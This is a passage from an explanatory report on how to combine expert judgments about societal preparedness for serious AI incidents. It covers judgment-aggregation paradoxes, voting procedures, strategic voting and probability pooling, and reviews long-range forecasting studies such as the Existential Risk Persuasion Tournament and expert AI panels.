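| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel votes two to one that detection would work, and two to one that containment would work. Under the panel's own standard, preparedness is therefore adequate, but the panel also votes two to one that it is inadequate. Each expert's answers are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the organiser counts the votes.

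### From contract law to expert panels

The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1993 with an invented court case. A defendant must pay damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Another thinks the contract was invalid but the defendant did what it forbade. The third thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. The defendant wins if the judges vote on damages, but loses if they vote on the two issues and then apply the law. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*.

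In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the same thing can happen to any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee or a political party. He called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, thinks Pettit changed the problem as well as its name. Kornhauser and Sager were concerned with two methods that give different results, while Pettit was concerned with a contradiction among the majority's opinions, regardless of which ones count as reasons. In a court, the law settles what the issues are and how they determine the outcome. Nobody has settled these questions for AI preparedness, so a panel's organiser has to choose the parts, and the experts may dispute the choice.

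The contradiction can be even starker with more parts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own a company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

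The same could happen when a response to an AI incident needs 12 capabilities at once. If each of three experts doubts that a different four are in place, every capability passes by two votes to one, but all three experts expect the response to fail. An official who saw only the votes on capabilities could miss that the panel expects failure.

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* estimates how often votes on two parts lead to a different verdict from a direct vote. If every combination of individual opinions is equally likely, the share approaches 25 percent as the panel grows. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, so this is only a rough guide. The paper also shows when a large panel is almost certain to contradict itself. Suppose each expert independently has the same chance, between 0.5 and 0.71, of accepting each of two parts. A majority will probably accept each part, but any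 one expert has a less than even chance of accepting both. With 12 parts, the upper limit rises from 0.71 to 0.94, so large majorities could accept each capability while the panel still votes that the response would fail.

### Why changing the voting rule is not enough

List and Pettit proved that no rule, whether majority voting or another, can solve the problem while meeting six conditions, each of which looks reasonable. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. Each person's answers must be complete and logically consistent. The first three conditions below concern how the rule works, and the other three concern the group's answers.

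- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of opinions the experts might hold, as long as each expert is consistent.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if the experts swap answers with each other, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The panel's answer on a statement depends only on the experts' answers on that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.
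- **Completeness.** For every statement, the panel accepts either the statement or its negation.
- **Consistency.** The panel never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- **Deductive closure.** The panel accepts every statement under consideration that follows from the ones it has accepted.

The votes of A, B and C are enough to show why the conditions conflict. A and B accept D, A and C accept R, and B and C accept "not both", so each statement has two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which statement they support. The panel must therefore accept all three or none.

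If the panel accepts all three of D, R and "not both", it contradicts itself, because "both" follows from D and R. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "both", because it has not accepted "not both". But "both" implies D, which the panel has not accepted.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of experts because we can add them in pairs. If one of each pair accepts both D and R and the other rejects both, each of the three statements gains one supporter. For an even number, suppose half the experts accept "both D and R" and the other half accept "not both". The rule must treat these two statements alike, so the panel accepts both statements or neither.

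Any way out must give up at least one condition. The table applies several to the three experts.

| Way out | Condition given up | Result for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Work only with panels whose opinions line up on one scale | Universal domain | No result, because these opinions do not line up |
| Let a chair decide | Anonymity | Whatever the chair thinks |
| Vote on D and R, then derive the verdict | Systematicity | Adequate |
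| Vote only on the verdict | Completeness | Not adequate, with no finding on D or R |
| Require more than two-thirds support | Completeness | No finding on anything |
| Accept every majority opinion and all that follows | Consistency | Both adequate and not adequate |
| Accept every majority opinion but draw no conclusions | Deductive closure | D and R both hold, but "both" does not |

Opinions line up in the required sense if the organiser can arrange an odd number of experts in a row so that, on every statement, those who say yes are all at one end. Majority voting is then consistent because the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. If C also came to doubt containment, the order A, B, C would work and the majority would share B's opinions. Discussion might line opinions up this way, but an organiser can't count on it.

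Systematicity is the easiest condition to criticise. Mongin thinks it has no ethical justification and is mainly a technical convenience, since different statements may deserve different treatment. For example, a panel could accept D, R or "both" only if every expert accepts it, and otherwise accept its negation. The results would always be consistent, because everyone accepts "both" exactly when everyone accepts D and R. But one pessimist among a hundred experts could block a finding of adequacy.

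Such rules are no longer available if the panel also votes on the standard itself, the claim that preparedness is adequate exactly when D and R are true. Later theorems, which Mongin (2018) reviews in *Judgment Aggregation*, drop the requirement to treat all statements alike. They require only that the panel's answer on each statement be determined by the votes on that statement, and that the panel accept anything its members unanimously accept. For a set of questions like the court's, the only rule that meets these requirements and always gives complete and consistent results is to adopt one person's opinions on everything. This is another reason for a government to set the standard before the panel meets.

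### Voting on the parts or on the verdict

Most of the debate concerns two of these options. In a *premise-based procedure*, the panel judges the parts of the question and derives the overall verdict from those judgments. In a *conclusion-based procedure*, each expert gives an overall verdict and the organiser combines only those verdicts.

The premise-based procedure makes the panel's reasons public, so critics can challenge them. The conclusion-based procedure lets people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons. That is often valuable in politics, but less so when assessing preparedness, since a minister also needs to know what to fix.

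The procedures also differ in accuracy. Suppose three experts each have a 0.7 chance of being right about detection and the same chance of being right about containment, and that all their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of the three are right about a given part is:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

If both parts would work, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict when the majority is right about each part, which has a probability of 0.784² ≈ 0.61. If the experts vote on the overall verdict instead, each votes "adequate" only if they think both parts would work, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three do so is 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³, or about 0.49.

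Now suppose exactly one part would fail. The premise-based procedure gives false assurance if the majority is right about the part that works and wrong about the other, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17. An individual makes the same mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the probability that at least two of three do so is 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 0.11.

| What is true | Premise-based procedure finds preparedness adequate | Conclusion-based procedure finds preparedness adequate |
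|---|---|---|
| Both parts would work | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one part would fail | 17% | 11% |
| Both parts would fail | 5% | 2% |

The premise-based procedure is better at recognising adequate preparedness but gives more false assurance. If each part independently has a 50 percent chance of working, the two procedures are right almost equally often, about 81 percent of the time. In that case, a government that considers false assurance even slightly worse than a false alarm should prefer the conclusion-based procedure.

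This fits the results in Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, which compared the procedures using the same kind of model and found that the premise-based procedure is usually right more often. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the panel is small, its members are not very reliable and the parts are unlikely to hold. It benefits from lucky mistakes, as when an expert who wrongly doubts containment and overlooks a failure in detection still correctly concludes that preparedness is inadequate.

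According to List, procedures should not be judged by how often they are right overall. If preparedness were adequate in only 1 percent of countries, a panel that always said "inadequate" would be right 99 percent of the time without learning anything. The table is more informative because it separates how often a procedure correctly finds preparedness adequate from how often it gives false assurance.

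A verdict that is right only because of lucky mistakes is also less useful to a government that wants to know where to spend money. The premise-based procedure has a 0.61 probability of getting both parts right, regardless of which parts are true, while the probability that a majority of experts are each right about both parts is only 0.49. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that, under their assumptions, the premise-based procedure is always more likely to be right for the right reasons.

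If society were adequately prepared, a panel of 101 such experts would almost always recognise it using the premise-based procedure, but only about 42 percent of the time using the conclusion-based procedure. The conclusion-based procedure gets worse as the panel grows because each expert has slightly less than an even chance of recognising that both parts work. Shared errors would make 101 real experts behave more like a much smaller panel.

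The premise-based procedure does badly when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List's example is a board that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. Each member may have a good chance of sensing a fault but a poor chance of naming the faulty component, so the board can vote that every component is sound even when one is faulty.

An emergency planner who has watched several exercises fail might be in the same position. Suppose a response has three parts, one of which is faulty. Each of three experts has a 0.6 chance of noticing that something is wrong, but is equally likely to blame any part. A majority vote on the overall verdict detects the problem 65 percent of the time. Majority votes on each part detect it only 31 percent of the time, because two experts have to blame the same part, and even then they may blame the wrong one.

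### Experts who vote for the verdict they want

Voting on the parts gives some experts a reason to misreport their opinions. B thinks preparedness is inadequate because containment would fail. If everyone votes honestly, the premise-based procedure yields a verdict of adequate. But if B also votes against detection despite trusting it, the panel rejects detection and concludes that preparedness is inadequate, as B believes. C can do the same by voting against containment.

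*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) distinguishes the opportunity to manipulate a panel's result from the incentive to do so. An expert who mainly cares about the overall verdict has an incentive to manipulate the result when possible, while one who mainly wants the panel to be right about each part does not.

If everyone cares mainly about the verdict, experts who think preparedness is adequate will vote yes on every part, and the others will vote no on every part. The premise-based procedure then always produces the same verdict as the conclusion-based one. Readers would also misunderstand the panel's reasons, because B and C would both vote against detection and containment, and readers would think two experts distrusted each part when only one does.

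Changing the voting rule offers little protection against manipulation. For questions linked in this way, Dietrich and List prove that only a dictatorship always produces complete and consistent answers, allows any statement to be accepted or rejected, and prevents anyone from manipulating the result. The conclusion-based procedure avoids the problem because the panel votes only on the overall verdict and makes no finding about the parts. On a single yes/no question, voting against your own opinion can only make that opinion less likely to win.

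This protection disappears if experts give probabilities and the organiser averages them. B could report 0 instead of 0.285 to bring the average verdict closer to B's true opinion, but doing so would not change the median.

Requiring reasons may help more than choosing a different rule. B would have to invent a flaw in monitoring and defend it to colleagues who know the subject. List says open discussion might discourage strategic voting, for example by making people fear exposure, but he considers it an open question how reliably this works.

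### When the order or wording decides the result

*Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma* (Dietrich, 2012) describes other ways to reach a consistent set of answers. Under a *sequential rule*, the group votes on statements in order of priority and skips any vote whose result already follows from earlier results. The panel's findings on A, B and C depend on that order.

| First vote | Second vote | What follows | Panel's finding |
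|---|---|---|---|
| D: yes | R: yes | Both: yes | Preparedness is adequate |
| Both: no | D: yes | R: no | Containment would fail |
| Both: no | R: yes | D: no | Detection would fail |

A sequential rule is reasonable if there is a good argument for the order of the questions, such as stronger evidence on one of them. Otherwise, whoever writes the agenda chooses the result by choosing the order.

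A *distance-based rule* adopts the consistent set of answers with the smallest total distance from the experts' answers. The simplest version measures distance by counting the answers that differ. A's answers differ from B's in two places and from C's in two, for a total of four. B's and C's answers also total four each. Rejecting everything gives five, so the rule ends in a three-way tie between A's, B's and C's answers.

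Counting differences on the verdict twice partly breaks the tie. A's answers then have a total difference of six, while B's and C's have five each. The panel would find preparedness inadequate but still couldn't say whether detection or containment was to blame. Distance-based rules give up systematicity because the panel's answer about detection can depend on what its members think about containment. They can be useful for larger panels with less symmetrical opinions, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each difference.

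Changing the questions a panel votes on can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) gives the example of a cabinet with three equal camps. The first thinks the country can afford a deficit and that education spending should therefore rise. The second agrees that a deficit is affordable but denies that this would justify more spending. The third thinks an affordable deficit would justify more spending, but that the country can't afford one. If ministers vote directly on education spending, a majority rejects an increase. If they vote instead on whether a deficit is affordable and whether an affordable deficit would justify the increase, majorities accept both claims, which commits the cabinet to the increase.

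A preparedness questionnaire could have the same problem. Suppose the organiser asks whether detection would work, and then whether detection and containment would either both work or both fail. The panel votes yes to the first question, since A and B trust detection. It votes no to the second, since B and C each expect one part to work and the other to fail. These two answers imply that containment would fail, even though two of the three experts think it would work.

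The premise-based procedure can also give different verdicts depending on how finely the panel divides the question. Suppose detection works if either the developer's monitors or the government's monitors raise the alarm. One expert trusts only the developer's monitors, another trusts only the government's, and a third trusts neither. A majority thinks that someone would raise the alarm, but if the panel voted on each set of monitors separately, it would reject both and conclude that detection fails. Bovens and Rabinowicz make this point with a similar example.

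### What changes when experts give probabilities

Much of the contradiction comes from turning uncertain opinions into yes-or-no votes. Suppose an expert gives detection and containment a probability of 0.7 each and considers them independent. The probability of both is then 0.49. These three probabilities are consistent, but the expert would vote yes on each part and no on the overall verdict. A panel of a hundred people who all held this view would contradict itself even though its members agreed.

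The linear pool keeps probabilities consistent too. The organiser can see this by averaging each expert's probabilities for the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and containment both work | 0.9025 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.491 |
| Only detection works | 0.0475 | 0.665 | 0.015 | 0.2425 |
| Only containment works | 0.0475 | 0.015 | 0.665 | 0.2425 |
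| Neither works | 0.0025 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

The averages add up to 1. The first two give detection a probability of 0.73, which matches the experts' average answer about detection. The probability of containment is also 0.73.

But an organiser who multiplies these two averages gets 0.54, not 0.49. If the threshold for adequate preparedness is 0.5, the two calculations give opposite verdicts. They differ because averaging does not preserve independence. All three experts consider detection and containment independent, but in the averaged probabilities, learning that detection works lowers the chance of containment from 0.73 to 0.67.

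This makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. Evidence that detection works counts against C, who expected it to fail. That makes A and B more credible, and B expects containment to fail.

The size of the difference depends on how the experts' opinions about the two parts are related:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is negative when experts who are more optimistic than average about one part tend to be more pessimistic than average about the other. Here it is −0.047, which accounts for the difference between 0.54 and 0.49.

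Averaging the overall verdicts is the better default when each expert has thought about the whole problem. It keeps each person's opinions together and allows that someone may be right about how the parts interact. Multiplying the averages for the two parts is defensible if there is good reason to think that detection and containment are independent, and that an expert's being right about one is little evidence of being right about the other. It may also be the only option if separate panels judged the two parts, since nobody then gave an overall verdict.

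Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the parts are independent. If the organiser knows only that each part has a probability of 0.73, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.73. Ignoring a link between the parts could therefore cause an error much larger than the difference between 0.49 and 0.54.

Giving experts different weights on different parts can matter even more. B builds monitoring tools and C plans for emergencies, so an organiser might use only B's answer on detection and only C's on containment. Both answers are 0.95, so their product is 0.90, although B and C each put the overall probability at 0.285. The 0.90 could be right if B and C doubt each other's fields out of ignorance, but it could be badly wrong if people tend to overrate the systems they work on.

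When there are many parts, whether the organiser averages or multiplies first can matter more than anything else. Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities. One expert gives each of them a probability of 0.99, another gives each 0.5, and both treat them as independent. Their overall probabilities are 0.89 and 0.0002, which average 0.44. If the organiser instead averages the answers on each capability first, every capability gets 0.745 and the product is only 0.03. Averaging first gives the lower result here, whereas it gave the higher one for the three-expert panel, because here the same expert is more optimistic about every capability.

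The difficulty remains under another averaging rule, the logarithmic pool. This rule does preserve independence when every expert assumes it, but it gives adequate preparedness a probability of 0.71 when applied to the four outcomes and 0.53 when applied directly to the verdicts.

Experts may also divide the question differently. One might consider detection and containment, while another considers what the developer, the cloud provider and the government would each do. The organiser cannot average their answers on the parts, but can average their overall probabilities if both use the same standard for adequacy. That average does not depend on how each expert reached their number. If the organiser instead averages the answers on each part and multiplies those averages, the result changes with how the question is divided. Splitting the panel's question in two moves the result from 0.49 to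 0.54.

List and Pettit note that people can even disagree about which claims are premises. An expert who saw a national exercise fail may start from the belief that preparedness is inadequate and infer that some part is weak. Another may judge each part first and then reach an overall verdict. A form with questions only about the parts would miss the first expert's best evidence, the failed exercise.

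### Asking for both the parts and the verdict

An organiser can avoid choosing between the two procedures in advance by asking each expert for the parts and the verdict. The commissioning government should first settle what counts as adequate, and the panel should agree on a list of parts. Each expert then gives three probabilities:

1. How likely is someone to detect the incident in time?
2. If someone does, how likely are the authorities to contain it?
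3. How likely is preparedness to be adequate under the agreed standard?

Multiplying each expert's first two answers gives their probability of both without assuming independence, because of how the second question is worded. The organiser should show experts this product only after they have answered the third question. Asking half the panel for the verdict first would help show whether the order affects the answers.

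Next, the organiser compares each expert's overall verdict with the product of that expert's answers on the parts. Suppose A gives 0.95 for each of the two parts and 0.80 for the overall verdict. The product is about 0.90, so A's answers are inconsistent. A may have misjudged how the two probabilities combine, or may be considering something the questions leave out, such as whether society could recover from the damage. If the questions do leave something out, the panel needs another part or the government needs to clarify its standard. The organiser should ask A about the mismatch before correcting any number.

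The published results should include the average for each part, the average verdict and, if confidentiality allows, each expert's full set of answers without names. The panel can logically publish majorities or averages that seem to conflict, because it is reporting what its members think and does not have to adopt a single position. List and Pettit's theorem is a problem for a court that must issue one coherent judgment, but an advisory panel can leave that judgment to the government.

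Any gap between the average verdict and the product of the averages deserves an explanation. If B and C give verdicts that match the products of their own answers and A gives 0.80, the average verdict is 0.46, while multiplying the averages gives 0.54. About 0.05 of the 0.08 gap arises because B and C doubt different parts, and about 0.03 because A's verdict is lower than the product of A's own answers.

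The panel needs a different discussion for each of these causes. A needs to explain what the list of parts leaves out. B and C need to hear each other's reasons, because the panel's probability would fall sharply if everyone accepted both sets of doubts. It would rise to about 0.90 if A persuaded the others that neither set was justified. If they still disagree afterward, the government at least knows that two of its three experts expect a failure but disagree about where, so its next exercise should test detection and containment separately.

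## How accurate experts are when answers come late or never

A panel's answers about detection, containment and the overall verdict can be consistent and still wrong. A government would normally judge how far to trust the panel by comparing its answers with events. For preparedness, that could take decades, and even then the comparison might show very little about how accurate the panel was.

### Why preparedness judgments are hard to check

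Serious AI incidents are rare, so forecasts about them can seldom be checked. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasting tournaments suit such subjects badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find good proxies for long-run outcomes, meaning earlier events that would show who is on the right track. Without a proxy, nobody can score an expert's estimate of the chance of containing an incident in 2040 until that year, and the expert may have retired by then.

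The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge. Precise forecasts can also become impossible to check if the information is secret or an agency stops measuring the variable. For example, a ministry could classify the results of AI emergency exercises.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a panel gives a 0.6 probability that the authorities would fail to contain an escaped model. The warning prompts the government to pass the missing law, and the authorities shut down the next escaped model within hours. The panel's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 0.5, although its warning is the reason the response worked. A reassuring forecast can also prove wrong if it leads the government to cut the response team's budget. The organiser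 can add the condition "if the law stays as it is", but if the law changes, nobody will learn the answer.

### What one non-event is worth

Suppose one expert gives a 1 percent chance that the authorities will fail to contain a serious AI incident in the next five years, and another gives 10 percent. Five years pass without a failure. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the first a 52 percent chance of being right and the second 48 percent.

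If both experts repeated their forecasts every five years, it would take 125 years without a failure for the evidence to favour the optimist by ten to one. A single failure would favour the pessimist by the same ratio.

A year without an incident may provide no evidence about whether the authorities could contain one. On the panel of three, A gives containment a probability of 0.95 and B gives it 0.30. If they agree on how likely an incident is, a year without one is equally likely on both views, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. An incident that the authorities contained would favour A by 0.95/0.30, or about 3 to 1, and one that they failed to contain would favour B by 0.70/0.05, or 14 to 1. Governments therefore have good reason to investigate near misses and hold exercises, and little reason to accept the absence of disasters as proof that the system works.

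### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Few researchers have waited long enough to score long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

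Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Both groups were well calibrated on average, and the specialists' advantage came mainly from knowing which countries were more likely to go nuclear.

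In forecasts about borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others). As the forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast.

This is mildly encouraging for the parts of preparedness that change slowly, such as whether a country will have given an agency emergency powers by 2035. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that seldom change, and 65 percent of the answers were zero. It is easier to be well calibrated on questions like these than on questions about an unfamiliar technology.

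The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. On average, proliferation specialists gave it an 11 percent chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18 percent. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but the likelihood ratio in their favour is only 0.89/0.82, or 1.09 to 1. If anyone had used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with Brier scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave probabilities of 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change the estimate.

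Averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, where a simple average slightly outperformed a more complex rule designed to combine information that different forecasters hold. The complex rule did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasts 25 years ahead differ mostly because of random error, which would make equal weights sensible for distant questions.

The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. A steady 10 percent risk in every five-year period adds up to 41 percent over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters who began with 10 percent or more gave later figures below what this formula implies. An organiser can ask about several periods and show experts the formula's result, though they may have good reasons to expect the risk to fall.

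### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to study forecasts of this kind for AI and other global threats. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages. They could win money for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Prizes for questions beyond 2030 depended on how well participants predicted each other's views, because the answers would come too late to use.

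According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. For human extinction, the median was 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. The groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI.

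| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Having no AI catastrophe by 2030 would favour the superforecasters' median over the experts' by only 1.003 to 1, and having none even by 2100 would raise that to only 1.11 to 1.

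Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

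Some participants offered more mundane explanations for why views barely moved. In comments on the announcement, one recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details of the original forecast were hard to remember. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Dropout may also have mattered, since one commenter put it at 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. The format probably isn't the whole explanation, because the institute's 2023 project included video calls and views barely moved there either.

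The sample also limits what the tournament can show about experts in general. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

The disagreement was about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy to a similar degree. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, which still left a sixfold difference. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks.

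### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, including for these four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving | 9.3% | 21.4% |
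| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. If each group were a single forecaster, the four outcomes would favour the experts by 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. The questions are not independent, because general progress in language models raises the scores on all of them, so multiplying these ratios to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence. It is safer to treat the four results as closer to one surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

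Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster technical change in general, which would explain why they did well on AI but badly on hydrogen.

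Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Weak evidence suggests that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Still, an organiser who has several years of data on response times should compare the experts' forecasts with a simple trend line.

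### Consequences for performance weighting

Performance weighting uses experts' short-run accuracy to decide how much to trust their answers to the target question. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

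Weighting participants by their performance on those 38 questions would therefore probably have left the overall estimate of AI risk roughly unchanged, but dependent on fewer people. Cooke's optimised cut-off often gives all the weight to one or two experts, so the estimate could have become simply what those few believed. The choice of seed questions could also have decided the result. Questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured the AI experts, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', while questions about green technology might have favoured the superforecasters.

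The tournament does not support giving some experts' forecasts of catastrophe risk in 2100 more weight because those experts did well on last year's questions. But it also does not show that short-run skill is useless over the long run. The correlations compare accuracy with opinions about risk, and nobody will know for decades which of those opinions were accurate. Any link between the two would also be hard to find with only 38 questions and groups of such similar skill.

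More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would therefore be strong evidence for the experts' forecast, which made that outcome nine times as likely, while a no would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, which made it 1.09 times as likely.

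### Biological risk, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This study comes closer to the question of preparedness because the participants were also asked how much particular safeguards would help.

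The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.25 percent when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about 90 percent of the added risk.

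These answers are easier to use than Saeri and colleagues' estimates under "pragmatic mitigations" because everyone judged the same named measures. But they do not show whether governments would pass or enforce the screening law. They are also very hard to check, because a year without such an epidemic would favour an estimate of 0.4 percent over one of 1.25 percent by less than 1.01 to 1.

Most of the study's participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had said that this ability would raise the annual risk of an epidemic fivefold, to 1.5 percent. They might not have stood by that estimate after o3's result, though, because an expert who sees AI pass the test years early may decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

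A later experiment somewhat supported that doubt. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent of those with access to language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Before the experiment, the median predictions of 77 forecasters were 27 percent with language models and 12 percent without.

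Superforecasters came closest, with 16 and 8 percent, and virologists were furthest away, with 40 and 30 percent. The groups were small, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but the ranking held in more than 75 percent of the researchers' resampling checks. Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. A panel on preparedness could easily make both mistakes.

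The experiment had less effect on views of the wider danger. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### A panel with a growing record

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and collects new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession but a great deal from person to person. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

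AI systems soon did better than some experts had forecast. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five of the 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them.

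In a spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

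These comparisons exaggerate any tendency to underestimate AI. If a forecast for 2030 is too low, people can find out in 2026, but they can't know that it was too high until 2030. The first clear errors will therefore nearly all be underestimates, even if the panel errs equally often in both directions. Panelists have at least revised their views in the direction of the evidence. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, and experts' rose by 0.20.

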